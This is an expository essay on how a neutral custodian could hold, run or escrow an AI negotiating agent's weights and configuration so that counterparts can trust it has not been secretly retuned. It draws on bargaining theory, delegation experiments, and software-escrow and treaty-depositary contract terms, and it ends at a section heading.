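# Neutral third-party hosting and escrow of an AI agent's weights and configuration

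## Why a counterpart needs proof that a delegate has not been changed

Custody of an AI agent means that a neutral third party stores the agent, runs it, or holds the keys that unlock it, so that people who deal with the agent can rely on it to remain what its owner declared it to be. The model is old. Software firms leave source code with escrow agents, governments name a depositary to keep the authentic text of a treaty, and inspectors put seals on nuclear material. For AI agents, custody is still mostly a proposal, and the case for it comes from bargaining theory.

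Suppose a firm sends an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers. The firm is the *principal*, the person, firm or state on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent is its *delegate*. The *counterpart* is a supplier who has to decide how far to rely on the delegate. The delegate's behaviour depends on its *weights* and its *configuration*. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its code determine how it responds. The configuration consists of the delegate's written instructions, the tools it can use, its memory, the sampling settings that control how random its answers are, and the software around it. *Retuning* is any change to the weights or configuration that alters how the delegate behaves. The *custodian* is a third party that both the principal and the counterpart accept.

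Principals can have good reasons to change their delegates, such as fixing a fault or adding a tool. But editing one sentence of the instructions can also make a stubborn negotiator quick to concede, and a counterpart that sees only the delegate's messages may not find out until it has already acted on an outdated description of the delegate.

### Binding oneself by appointing an agent

A principal can gain by using a delegate that it cannot change. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic explanation. When two sides negotiate a price, each would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. A side therefore gains an advantage if the other can see that it has lost the ability to concede. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little,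 because the seller knows that the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and no more, and the board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

Schelling says an agent helps its principal when its instructions are difficult or impossible to change and the other side can see both the instructions and their inflexibility. If the other side cannot see both, the principal gives up its freedom to change the instructions and gains nothing. Schelling also describes agents who bind their principals for their own reasons. For example, an insurance company carries out a threat to go to court when a private motorist might not, because it has to keep up its reputation for later accidents.

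Schelling also saw a weakness in such devices. If the buyer has bound himself by a bet with a third party, the seller can pay that third party to release him. The remedy Schelling imagines in a footnote roughly resembles a custodian. He describes institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating, so that nobody can tempt them in any single case.

A model with frozen weights and a frozen configuration is almost literally a delegate with fixed instructions. But those instructions are far easier to change than those of a messenger who has already left and can't be reached.

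### An entry game

A small game shows how much depends on the freeze. An incumbent firm (the principal) has a market to itself, and an entrant (the counterpart) is deciding whether to come in. The incumbent has left its response to a delegate, which can fight the entrant, for example with a price war, or accommodate it. Payoffs are in units of profit.

| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
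| Entrant stays out | 0 | 4 |
| Entrant enters, delegate fights | −1 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, delegate accommodates | 2 | 2 |

Suppose first that the incumbent acts for itself, without a delegate. If the entrant enters, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 2 from accommodating, so it accommodates. The entrant foresees this and enters, and each side gets 2. This is the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The game also has a second Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. Here the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, but this equilibrium depends on a threat the incumbent would not want to carry out.

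A delegate that will always fight makes the incumbent's threat credible. An entrant that knows about the delegate expects −1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it stays out and there is no price war. The incumbent then earns 4 instead of 2.

If the incumbent can again retune the delegate in secret, it will do so once the entrant comes in, because one edit would save it the 2 units it would lose by fighting. It will do this even if it sincerely meant the threat the day before. The entrant can work this out in advance, so it enters, and the commitment fails before anyone has retuned anything. The incumbent could also make the change before entry, with a hidden instruction to fight in every demonstration but accommodate a real entrant.

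Most real cases lie somewhere between a certain freeze and a free hand. Let *q* be the chance, as the entrant sees it, that the incumbent will have switched the delegate to accommodate by the time it responds. Entry then brings the entrant 2 with probability *q* and −1 with probability 1 − *q*:

2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1

Entry pays when this is positive, that is, when *q* is above one third. Custody has to keep *q* below one third.

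*q* is the entrant's estimate, so an incumbent that would never touch its delegate gains nothing from its restraint if the entrant puts it at a half. The incumbent has a reason to attempt the switch whenever entry occurs, so *q* is in effect the chance that an attempt succeeds. Custody must therefore defeat more than two attempts in three, and the entrant must believe that it does.

That standard is easy to meet only because of the payoffs chosen. If the entrant gains *a* when its entry is accommodated and loses *b* when it is fought, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* rises from 2 to 9 while *b* stays at 1, the threshold drops from one third to one tenth. The standard also becomes harder for the custodian to meet over time. If there is a 3 per cent chance each month that the delegate is permanently altered without anyone noticing, *q* passes one third after fourteen months.

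The custodian leaves the entrant in this game with 0 instead of 2, so the entrant "accepts" the custodian only in the sense of believing it. When a delegate is used to make a promise, the counterpart can want custody too. A buyer who must build a factory before a supplier's delegate names its price wants that delegate frozen as much as the supplier does, because otherwise the factory will not be built. Custody will probably find more willing customers among people making promises than among people making threats, but both must convince the counterpart that the delegate has not been changed.

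### Contracts that the other side cannot see

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI delegates existed. Their delegates are people, typically managers, and the pay contract takes the place of the configuration. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on sales will fight a new rival harder than the firm's owner would. Economists asked what happens when the rival cannot read the contract.

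Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that unobservable contracts cannot serve as commitments, in the sense that the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with or without them. Intuitively, a rival cannot react to terms it does not see, so the principal gains nothing from terms that make the agent act against the principal's interest. The result requires common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and it requires the principal and agent to have the same preferences over income and effort.

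Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases, and his exceptions follow from that. When they fail, clauses that the principal wrote only to motivate the agent or to share risk can also commit the agent. For instance, a rival who knows that managers in a trade usually earn most of their pay from sales bonuses can expect them to compete aggressively, even without reading any particular contract. It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI, because a software delegate needs no bonus to make it work and bears no risk that must be shared. The nearest equivalent may be a disposition left by a model's original training, if the principal cannot easily remove it and counterparts know of it from other dealings.

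Katz's result also does not settle which outcome occurs in the entry game, because that game has two Nash outcomes and he compares whole sets of them. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, studied games in which one side moves after the other, assuming that the outsider can see whether it faces a delegate but cannot see the delegate's terms. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, worth 5 to himself and 1 to the responder, or a high offer, worth 1 to himself and 5 to the responder. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The responder may hire a delegate on a tough contract, which rewards the delegate for rejecting the low offer, or on a weak one, which rewards the delegate for accepting any offer. A low offer earns the proposer 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer earns him 1 either way.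 He should therefore offer low if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one fifth, as with *q* in the entry game, though the number differs.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that hiring a delegate should leave the proposer certain that her contract is tough, because nobody would pay her to do what the responder would have done for free. On this reasoning, delegation benefits the responder even when the terms are secret, as long as the delegate costs less than the 4 units at stake. A principal that paid for custody might send a similar signal. But the argument assumes that nobody rewrites the contract once the game has begun.

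In *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) later removed that assumption. A contract changes the outcome only by making the delegate act, at some point in the game, against the joint interest of principal and delegate. If play reaches that point, both gain by cancelling the contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that if renegotiation is frictionless, only the subgame perfect outcomes remain, which in the entry game means entry and accommodation.

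They then found that the commitment can survive if the principal cannot see what the other side did. Contracts are then incomplete, because payments can depend on the delegate's action but not on the move she is responding to. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008), an earlier version of the work, gives an example. A proposer can make a stingy offer, worth 2 to himself and 1 to the responder, or a generous one, worth 1 to himself and 2 to the responder. The responder's delegate collects the responder's share and owes her principal 2 if she accepts and 0.5 if she rejects. She rejects a stingy offer because she would lose 1 by accepting and only 0.5 by rejecting. She accepts a generous offer because she then breaks even. If she reports a stingy offer and asks for easier terms, the principal suspects that the offer was generous and that she wants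 to keep more of it. The principal therefore refuses to change the contract. The proposer foresees this and makes the generous offer.

The protection is fragile, as the second example shows. In this game, the two sides gain only by coordinating, and the delegate can offer the principal a guaranteed 2.5 instead of an expected 2. The principal does better by accepting the offer, whatever the other side has done, so the commitment fails.

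The entry game is like the second example. Under any contract that makes the incumbent's delegate fight, the delegate can propose new terms after entry. It would pay the principal one unit more for accommodating than the original contract required after a fight, and slightly more than the original contract required in every other case. The principal gains by agreeing, even if it doesn't know whether anyone has entered. The delegate gains too, because accommodating raises their combined payoff from 0 to 2.

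Other frictions can be more effective. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1988 model by Mathias Dewatripont in which an incumbent signs a contract with its labour union before a rival decides whether to enter the market. By the time the union can propose new terms, the incumbent has learned something about its own position that the union doesn't know. This makes the contract harder to rewrite, so it may still deter entry. They also cite a 1995 model by Bernard Caillaud and colleagues that is closer to the AI case, because the principal announces a contract publicly and may then change it in secret. In that model, whether the announcement has any effect depends on the kind of competition between the two sides.

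In all these models, changing the contract requires the consent of both the principal and the delegate, who has her own financial interests and can refuse. The principal of an AI delegate can retune it alone, so the frictions that protect commitments in the models mostly disappear. A custodian can restore one by making changes depend on someone else's consent. In the entry game, the entrant cannot fill this role, because once it has entered, both firms do better under accommodation. Requiring both firms to agree to changes would therefore protect a promise but not this threat. The firms together gain 5 units from switching to accommodation, and could offer the custodian a share of that gain.

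Fershtman and Kalai, in *Unobserved Delegation*, treat visibility as a matter of degree. In their analysis, the benefit of using a delegate whom the other side cannot directly observe depends on whether the principal gives the delegate instructions or incentives, whether the game repeats, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation anyway. Custody of an AI delegate is a case of instructions, and it can be seen as a way of raising the probability of observation.

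### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments with people support the theory that a commitment is more valuable when the counterpart can see it, though they fit the theory less well on other points. The closest comparison of open with hidden delegation comes from the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests a division of money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with little or nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that a responder who used an unobserved delegate ended up with a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. When the delegate's incentives were visible, the party who sent the delegate gained, whether it was the proposer or the responder. So a commitment that the counterpart cannot see can be worse than no commitment. However, the loss came from what proposers expected of human delegates,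 and people might expect something different of a machine.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studied commitment without a delegate. Pairs divided 12 euros; if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. In the baseline, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In a second version, the computer showed the proposer that minimum before he made his offer, and the responder could not go below it afterwards. A purely selfish responder should then demand 10 of the 12 euros, but responders committed to demanding roughly half. The visible commitment also had a benefit that the theory did not predict. In late rounds almost no money was wasted, while in the baseline responders kept rejecting small offers and losing the gains from agreement.

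A counterpart may not give way even when it can see how the delegate has been set up. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had 72 students in Berlin play the owners and managers of competing firms. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a bonus for sales, and everyone in the market saw the choice. In equilibrium both owners pick the sales bonus, but across three versions of the experiment owners picked it in only 32, 29 and 48 of 180 cases, or 16 to 27 per cent of the time. They had good reason to avoid it, because when only one firm had the sales bonus, the rival's manager should have cut production to 16 units but produced much more. Similarly, an entrant may know that the delegate will fight and enter anyway, and a custodian cannot prevent that.

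Landeo and Spier (2015) studied a question closer to retuning, which is whether the parties can revise a commitment after the other side has moved. In *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*, 105 participants at Yale played in groups of three, as an established seller, a buyer and a cheaper entrant. The seller offered the buyer a contract with damages of 100, 500 or 1,000 tokens, payable if the buyer later switched to the entrant. High damages force the entrant to cut its price, so the seller captures part of the entrant's advantage. The contract was final in two of the four conditions, and in the other two the seller could propose new terms after seeing the entrant's price. Against a low-cost entrant, selfish and rational players should settle on damages of 1,000 when the contract is final and 100 when it is not.

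When contracts were final, none of the 90 cases with a low-cost entrant ended with damages of 100, although the most common figure was 500, not 1,000. When contracts could be revised, sellers and buyers actively used that option in 35 per cent of all cases. Among those with a low-cost entrant, the most common pattern was, as predicted, that the entrant asked a high price of 1,100 and the seller lowered damages to 100. In the remaining cases, sellers often kept their higher damages and still did well. Landeo and Spier think entrants held back because they feared buyers would punish a greedy price. The power to revise therefore weakened the commitment considerably but did not eliminate it. This gives an AI principal little reassurance, because the revisions were open offers that needed a buyer's acceptance, and the restraint seems to have come from the participants' sense of fairness.

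A firm could also cheat more crudely, by answering by hand or through another model under its AI delegate's name. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports a three-player ultimatum game in which the proposer could hand his decision to a third party, and the responder could not check whether he had. This allowed "false delegation", in which the proposer decides for himself and says that the third party did.

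Using delegates has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. Schotter and colleagues (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found that bargaining became substantially less efficient when agents did it for their principals. Schelling had warned that this can happen when both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions. Two delegates in third-party custody, each unable to change a demand that the other cannot meet, would be an extreme case.

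### What AI researchers have made of the idea

Commitment is a prominent topic in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and the people behind them can reach mutually good outcomes. It is one of the main headings in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program equilibrium, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it moves. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can then cooperate even if they meet only once, by each submitting a program that cooperates exactly when the other program is a copy of itself. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied principals who delegate a game to representatives and coordinate on instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as the default instructions would.

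This work mostly assumes that the program one side inspects is the program that will run, which is what custody is meant to ensure, and examines what follows. The literature has given much less attention to the more practical problem of ensuring this for several hundred gigabytes of weights on the principal's own servers. No published experiment appears to have placed an AI delegate with a neutral custodian and measured whether counterparts then behave differently. The evidence that they would is indirect and comes from the studies of human bargainers.

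### Three forms of custody

The *deposit* is the full set of exact weights, configuration and documents that the principal hands over. A custodian can do three different things with it, each protecting the counterpart against different moves.

In *passive escrow*, the custodian stores a copy of the delegate but does not run it, and the principal keeps running the delegate on its own machines. If a dispute arises, an examiner can test whether the delegate that acted matches the stored copy. The agreement may also provide for *release*, which means the custodian hands the deposit to a party when agreed conditions are met. Passive escrow does not stop the incumbent in the entry game from switching its delegate the moment the entrant arrives, so it can deter the switch only through a later penalty. The switch is worth 2 units to the incumbent, so if an examination would expose it half the time,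 the penalty has to exceed 4 units, which is more than the incumbent earns from an uncontested market. The incumbent must also be unable to negotiate its way out of the penalty.

*Hosted custody* addresses the secret switch directly. The custodian runs the delegate on machines that it controls, and the principal can reach the delegate only through channels that the agreement allows, so an incumbent that regrets its threat cannot edit the delegate itself. Two risks remain. The custodian may let a change through, or the principal may go around the delegate, as in false delegation. Suppose the entrant puts the first risk at 10 per cent and the second, independently, at 20 per cent. Then *q* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, just low enough to keep the entrant out. Counterparts can reduce the second risk by treating only messages from the custodian as binding. The first depends on the custodian's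 competence and on its resistance to *capture*, which means serving one party, its owner or its host state instead of its agreed duties.

With *key custody*, the principal encrypts the weights, and the custodian holds the decryption key or controls its release. If the principal keeps the encrypted file and no readable copy, neither party can run the delegate alone. This suits a principal that will not show its weights to anyone, because a custodian with only the key cannot read them. Key custody controls who can start the delegate and when, but it does much less to control what happens afterward. A principal that receives the key can decrypt the weights and alter them, unless the machine that decrypts them prevents it. Encrypting one set of weights also does not stop the incumbent from running a different, softer model instead.

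## The custodian's contract: lessons from software escrow and depositaries

All three forms of custody need a contract that specifies what the custodian should do with the deposit and whose instructions it should follow. The closest model is source-code escrow, which protects a customer against abandonment by releasing the code when the supplier fails. *Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024), an article by two managers at the escrow firm SES Secure, dates the practice to the 1980s. A delegate's custodian could reuse many of escrow's arrangements, but for almost the opposite purpose. It would hold the delegate to protect a counterpart against alteration, and should usually release nothing.

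### How a source-code escrow works

Developers usually distribute software as object code, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read or modify. They keep the source code, which programmers edit, to themselves. If a developer goes out of business, its customers can no longer get faults fixed. Raymond (2007), in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, describes the usual compromise, in which a neutral agent holds the source code and gives it to the customer only if the developer fails in a way the two have defined in advance.

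The two escrow contracts examined here each have three parties: the depositor (the developer), the beneficiary (the customer) and the escrow agent. SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Source Code Escrow Agreement* (2000) names a London company, the Global Name Registry, as the developer. The other contract is a 2016 form from the escrow firm Iron Mountain, made out for the gambling-technology company IGT, in a meeting file of the Louisiana Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018).

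The depositor sends in the source code with a written description, and the escrow agent does little to check it. Iron Mountain compares the delivery with the description by eye, and a customer who wants more must order tests. Testing can be worthwhile, since over 76 per cent of deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete, according to Iron Mountain's *Escrow Verification Services FAQ*.

The deposit also has to be updated as the product changes. SourceFile requires each new version to be deposited within 30 days of its release to the customer. Under the Iron Mountain form, the customer must watch for missed updates itself unless one of the parties has ordered a tracking service. Iron Mountain will remove or replace deposited material only on written instructions from both sides, a rule that a delegate's custodian could adopt with few changes.

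SourceFile's contract allows the code to be released under three conditions: the developer requests it, the developer stops doing business in the ordinary way, or some event shows "with reasonable certainty" that the developer cannot or will not meet its obligations, such as correcting defects. When a customer reports that one of these has occurred, SourceFile forwards the notice to the developer, which then has 30 days to send "contrary instructions", a written statement that the condition has not occurred or has been cured. If the developer sends none, the customer receives a copy of the code. An Iron Mountain clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* allows only ten business days.

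Release does not make the customer the owner of the code. Under SourceFile's terms, the customer may normally use the code only to maintain and support the software it has licensed, and must keep the code secret and destroy it when the licence ends. *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that these rights typically last as long as the original licence, and that the customer must keep paying for that licence.

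### When the two sides give conflicting instructions

If the developer objects to a release, SourceFile, the escrow agent, keeps the code until both sides give it joint instructions, or until five business days after it receives a court order or an arbitrator's final decision. It may also begin an *interpleader* action, a lawsuit in which someone holding property that others claim asks a court to make them settle the matter between themselves. SourceFile then does not have to choose between two customers and risk a lawsuit from the loser.

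Raymond describes a less common arrangement, "demand release", in which the escrow agent hands over the code as soon as the customer asserts that a release condition has occurred. A developer who disagrees has to seek a remedy afterwards. The two arrangements differ in who has the code during the dispute, which can matter more than the outcome.

It is less obvious what "keeping" the deposit means for a delegate in hosted custody, because the custodian could leave the delegate running or switch it off, and neither is neutral. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game regrets its threat once the entrant has arrived. If a dispute suspends the delegate, the incumbent can start one and then accommodate the entrant itself. The contract should therefore require the custodian to keep running the delegate unchanged until the dispute is over, with a narrow exception for a delegate that is causing serious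 harm.

The effect of silence needs to change too. A developer that ignores SourceFile's notice for 30 days loses control of its code. But if a principal asks to withdraw its delegate and the counterpart says nothing, the custodian should treat the silence as a refusal. Otherwise the principal could send the request when the counterpart is unlikely to notice it.

A rule of joint instructions protects a promise but not a threat that both firms want to cancel, as in the entry game. To support a threat, a contract would have to rule out joint instructions for the whole term. The firms could still try to amend the contract, but under SourceFile's terms all the parties, including the escrow agent, must sign an amendment. A custodian with the same clause could refuse to sign, and would have good reason to if, like the institutions Schelling imagined, it depended on a reputation for never renegotiating.

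### When the depositor becomes insolvent

An escrow is most useful when the developer is failing, but that is also when bankruptcy law can interfere with it. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee, who manages an insolvent firm's property for its creditors, may reject an *executory* contract, meaning one in which both sides still have important duties to perform. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt firm reject a technology licence. Lubrizol, the licensee, lost its right to use the technology and could only claim damages from the bankrupt firm.

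Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology* (Westermeier, 2010) explains the two options this gives the licensee. The licensee can treat the licence as terminated and claim damages, which usually brings in very little, or it can keep its rights as they stood at the bankruptcy filing. If it keeps its rights, it must go on paying royalties without deducting its losses, and it gets no more maintenance, support or new versions. The 1988 text on GovInfo extends the second option to rights under "any agreement supplementary to such contract". That wording covers an escrow agreement, and both the SourceFile and the Iron Mountain contracts refer to section 365(n) and describe themselves as supplementary.

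Lawyers disagree about whether a clause can release the code simply because the developer has filed for bankruptcy. Westermeier considers such clauses enforceable. Raymond is less sure, because section 365(e) generally invalidates terms that change a contract solely because one party is insolvent, and section 365(n) does not clearly override it. He suggests making release depend on the trustee's rejection of the licence or on a material breach.

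A supplier that bargains with a principal's AI agent would probably be in a weaker position than a software customer, because section 365(n) protects licensees and the supplier normally has no licence to use the agent. The trustee might reject the custody agreement and demand the weights back as the bankrupt firm's property, leaving the supplier with about as little protection as Lubrizol had.

One possible remedy is to give each counterpart a narrow licence, such as a right to question the delegate through the custodian, and to make the custody agreement supplementary to that licence. The counterpart would keep only the rights that existed on the filing date, which is a drawback for a software customer but suits a counterpart who wants the delegate to stay the same. The idea is untested, though, and a trustee might get around it by selling the weights free of the licence. Raymond discusses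 *Precision Industries* (2003), in which an appeals court let a bankrupt landlord sell land free of a tenant's right to occupy it. At least one lawyer has warned that the same reasoning could apply to intellectual property licences.

Holding an AI agent's weights in escrow does not force a bankrupt principal to honor the contracts the agent made for it. If the agent has agreed a price for next year's deliveries, the bankruptcy trustee may be able to reject that supply contract even though the weights remain intact.

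### Depositaries for treaties and seeds

Treaty law gives depositaries a general duty of impartiality, which the escrow forms lack. A treaty's depositary keeps the original text and handles the formal communications about it. According to a United Nations summary of practice, the role arose as treaties gained more parties and exchanging documents among all of them became too complicated. The states instead signed a single copy and entrusted it to one of them, usually the conference host. Later they turned increasingly to international organisations, and by the end of 1993 the UN Secretary-General was depositary for 436 multilateral agreements.

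Article 76 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires a depositary to act impartially, even when a state disputes how it does its job. Article 77 lists the depositary's functions, which include keeping the original, preparing certified copies, checking that documents are in proper form, and informing the parties of what it receives. The depositary must also report any disagreement with a state about its work to the other states, or to the competent body of the international organisation concerned.

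A custody contract could copy these provisions almost word for word. It could also borrow from Article 78, under which a message sent through a depositary counts as received by another state only when the depositary has informed that state. If the same rule applied to a delegate, a principal's request for a change would have no effect until the counterpart had learned of it.

A delegate's counterpart depends much more on the custodian's honesty than a state depends on a treaty depositary's. States often accept a depositary that is itself a party to the treaty. The US government, for example, keeps the original of the UN Charter. This works because the text is public and every party has a certified copy, so someone would soon notice a change. But a delegate's weights are usually secret, and the counterpart has no copy to compare them with.

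The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway stores duplicates of seed collections from other gene banks. It holds them under what NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that helps run the vault, calls "black-box conditions" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: depositors still own their seeds, and only they can withdraw them. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), the seeds stay in sealed envelopes inside sealed boxes unless the depositor agrees otherwise. The ministry may not pass them to anyone else without the depositor's instructions, and must tell the depositor if customs officers or other authorities have opened a box.

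A principal that fears for its weights would like all of this. But the depositor may withdraw any or all of its seeds at any time by written notice, and the ministry then has up to a year to return them. This clause is sensible for a backup, because nobody else relies on the seeds staying in the vault. For a delegate, it would let the principal end the commitment whenever it became inconvenient. The ministry also takes no responsibility for monitoring whether the seeds in the sealed boxes can still grow, and a custodian that never looks inside a deposit cannot assure a counterpart that it contains the right delegate.

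### Rewriting the clauses

The table compares common terms with the terms a delegate would need. The *manifest* is a signed list of the items in the deposit and the conditions for using each one.

| Clause | In existing contracts | For a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Iron Mountain needs instructions from both sides; a Svalbard depositor can withdraw alone | The principal cannot withdraw the deposit before the term ends |
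| Alteration | The developer adds each new version | The custodian keeps and runs only what the manifest lists, and any change follows a procedure agreed at the start |
| Notice | Both sides hear of accepted deposits | Both sides hear at the same time of every request for access, change or withdrawal, and of any official order the custodian may lawfully disclose |
| Term | One year at Iron Mountain, three at SourceFile, then yearly renewal | Fixed dates that cover the whole period in which the counterpart is exposed |
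| Release | The customer gets the code if the developer fails | Neither side gets the deposit during the term; an independent examiner may inspect it in a dispute |
| End | The agent returns or destroys the material | The custodian returns or deletes the deposit and confirms this to both sides |

The ban on release protects the principal. A counterpart that obtained the weights and configuration could rehearse the negotiation thousands of times and find the lowest price the delegate would accept. For the same reason, an examiner should report only whether the deposit matches the delegate that acted.

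A fixed term binds the principal in the same way as Schelling's board of directors that cannot meet for several months. Ordinary escrow terms are too loose for this. Iron Mountain, for example, may resign on 60 days' notice after the first year. The two sides can then jointly name a successor, but if they send no joint instructions within 60 days, Iron Mountain returns physical material to the depositor and erases electronic deposits. A principal that wanted to escape its commitment could refuse to agree on a successor, so a delegate's contract should name one at the outset.

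Unpaid fees can also end the contract. Iron Mountain may terminate if a bill remains unpaid 30 days after a warning, although any party may pay it. A principal should therefore pay for the full term in advance, so that it cannot end the commitment by withholding payment.

The Iron Mountain form also lets the customer, but not the developer, end the agreement alone on 60 days' notice. This does no harm if a delegate is making a promise, since a counterpart that cancels gives up only its own protection. In the entry game it would defeat the threat, because the entrant could cancel the custody, wait 60 days and then enter.

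The custodian also has to know whose instructions to follow. SourceFile's contract lets it act on an email from anyone who appears to be authorised, and treats every employee of the developer and the customer as authorised. Under terms like these, one forged message could undo a delegate's commitment. The contract should name the few officers who can give instructions and require signatures that the custodian can verify. A more useful SourceFile term lets new customers join an existing agreement by signing a short form. A delegate that deals with hundreds of suppliers would need something similar.

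At the end of the term, the principal will want the custodian to delete its copies, but deleting them immediately could destroy evidence needed in a dispute. SourceFile allows claims against itself for up to a year after the event that gave rise to them. A custodian with that rule should keep a sealed copy for at least that long, and delete it only when no claim is pending.

### Is escrow worth the trouble?

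Some lawyers doubt that source-code escrow achieves much even for software customers. In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001) argued that escrow may be unnecessary because escrow agents rarely release anything, the protected software has a short life, and businesses were moving to open-source programs. He also criticised the agents' arrangements for confidentiality, limited liability and indemnity.

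The rarity of releases is only weak evidence against the value of escrow. As Raymond notes, customers also want escrow for leverage over a developer whose support disappoints them, and developers are wary of it partly for that reason. A release clause can therefore affect a developer's conduct even if no one invokes it, much as the delegate's threat in the entry game works without a price war. Regular updates partly answer the objection that software has a short life, provided that developers send them. Open source helps only customers who can find a suitable open program.

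The objection about rare releases mostly doesn't apply to a delegate, since a custodian that releases nothing may be doing exactly what it should. But a counterpart can't infer much from an escrow firm's long history, because years without a release are weak evidence of how the firm will behave under pressure. Publishing the delegate's weights doesn't replace custody, either. It lets anyone study them, but the counterpart still doesn't know whether the principal is running those weights or others.

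The problem of software's short life does carry over, in a different form. A software customer worries that the deposit will fall behind the product, whereas a principal with a frozen delegate has to keep using the old version while its competitors adopt better ones. That disadvantage grows with the length of the term, which favours freezing a delegate for a single negotiation rather than for years.

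Mezrich's complaint about liability is the most serious one for a delegate. SourceFile's contract excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, which would be most of what a counterpart lost if someone secretly altered a delegate. The developer and the customer must also indemnify SourceFile against claims arising from its work, unless it has committed fraud or wilful or reckless misconduct, so a customer could end up paying for SourceFile's ordinary carelessness. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food goes further, limiting its liability for negligent damage to the cost of packing and shipping new samples.

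These limits are tolerable when the depositor has another copy and the escrow agent charges a modest fee. They are much less tolerable for a buyer that has built a factory because it trusted a supplier's frozen delegate. The custodian could instead promise to pay a fixed sum if an examiner finds an unauthorised change, so that the buyer would not have to prove lost profits. The custodian would charge more for this promise, and both sides could get some idea from the price of how confident it was in its controls.

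### What escrow firms sell for AI

Escrow firms already market their services for hosted software and for AI, though their own descriptions are not evidence of how well those services work. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* lists the usual conditions for release, such as the licensor closing down or ending support for its product, and mentions alternatives for software that customers use online. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, a contract for such online software, covers access credentials as well as source code. It requires a first deposit within 20 business days and another after each new release. An escrow agent with working credentials is closer to hosted custody than one with only a stored copy, but the purpose is still to keep a service available to its customers.

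Ryan and Sweet argue that an escrow agreement can include the code that runs a large language model and should also cover the underlying data. They do not mention the weights, which a delegate's custodian would need most. But they write that firms can now tailor agreements to a client's needs, so a principal looking for custody in 2026 could start from one of these products and negotiate different terms. The first term to change would be the duty to deposit every new release, because in a delegate's contract it would amount to standing permission to retune the delegate.

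## What is deposited and how it is checked

A custody contract freezes only what its manifest lists. If the manifest covers only the weights, the principal can rewrite the delegate's instructions without breaching the contract. The same weights can also perform differently on different hosts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions such differences between companies that serve identical open-weight models, and suggests they are caused by the templates that format each conversation, the serving software, and *quantisation* (storing weights with fewer digits to save memory).

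### What has to stay the same

| Item | What it does | How changing it alone could alter a negotiating delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine, with the model's code, how the delegate responds | Further training on transcripts of quick deals makes it concede sooner |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that the model reads | A new version splits "1,250.00" differently, and the delegate misreads some prices |
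| System instructions | Give the delegate its standing orders | "Never go below $90" becomes "Try not to go below $90" |
| Tool definitions | Describe the programs the delegate can call | The tool for accepting an offer now asks the principal for approval first |
| Memory and retrieval data | Supply notes and documents | A new note says the supplier is nearly insolvent, so the delegate holds out for a lower price |
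| Sampling settings | Control how random the answers are | More randomness makes an unlikely concession more common |
| Filters | Block or rewrite messages | A filter removes the words "final offer", and with them the delegate's ultimatum |
| Surrounding software | Passes messages back and forth and counts rounds | Talks end after three rounds instead of ten, before the delegate would have compromised |
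| Runtime version | Carries out the model's arithmetic | Coarser rounding tips a borderline offer from "reject" to "accept" |

In *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, Weigl, Binder and colleagues criticise escrow practice for concentrating on source code and documentation, when an ordinary software project also needs compilers, test scripts, databases and outside web services.

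Memory is the most awkward item because it has to change after deposit, since a delegate must remember the offers it receives to be useful. The deposit can fix the memory's starting contents and the program that adds to it. The contract can allow only messages from the negotiation to enter the memory, because a principal that could insert its own notes could steer the delegate without changing any deposited file.

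### Hashes and a small manifest

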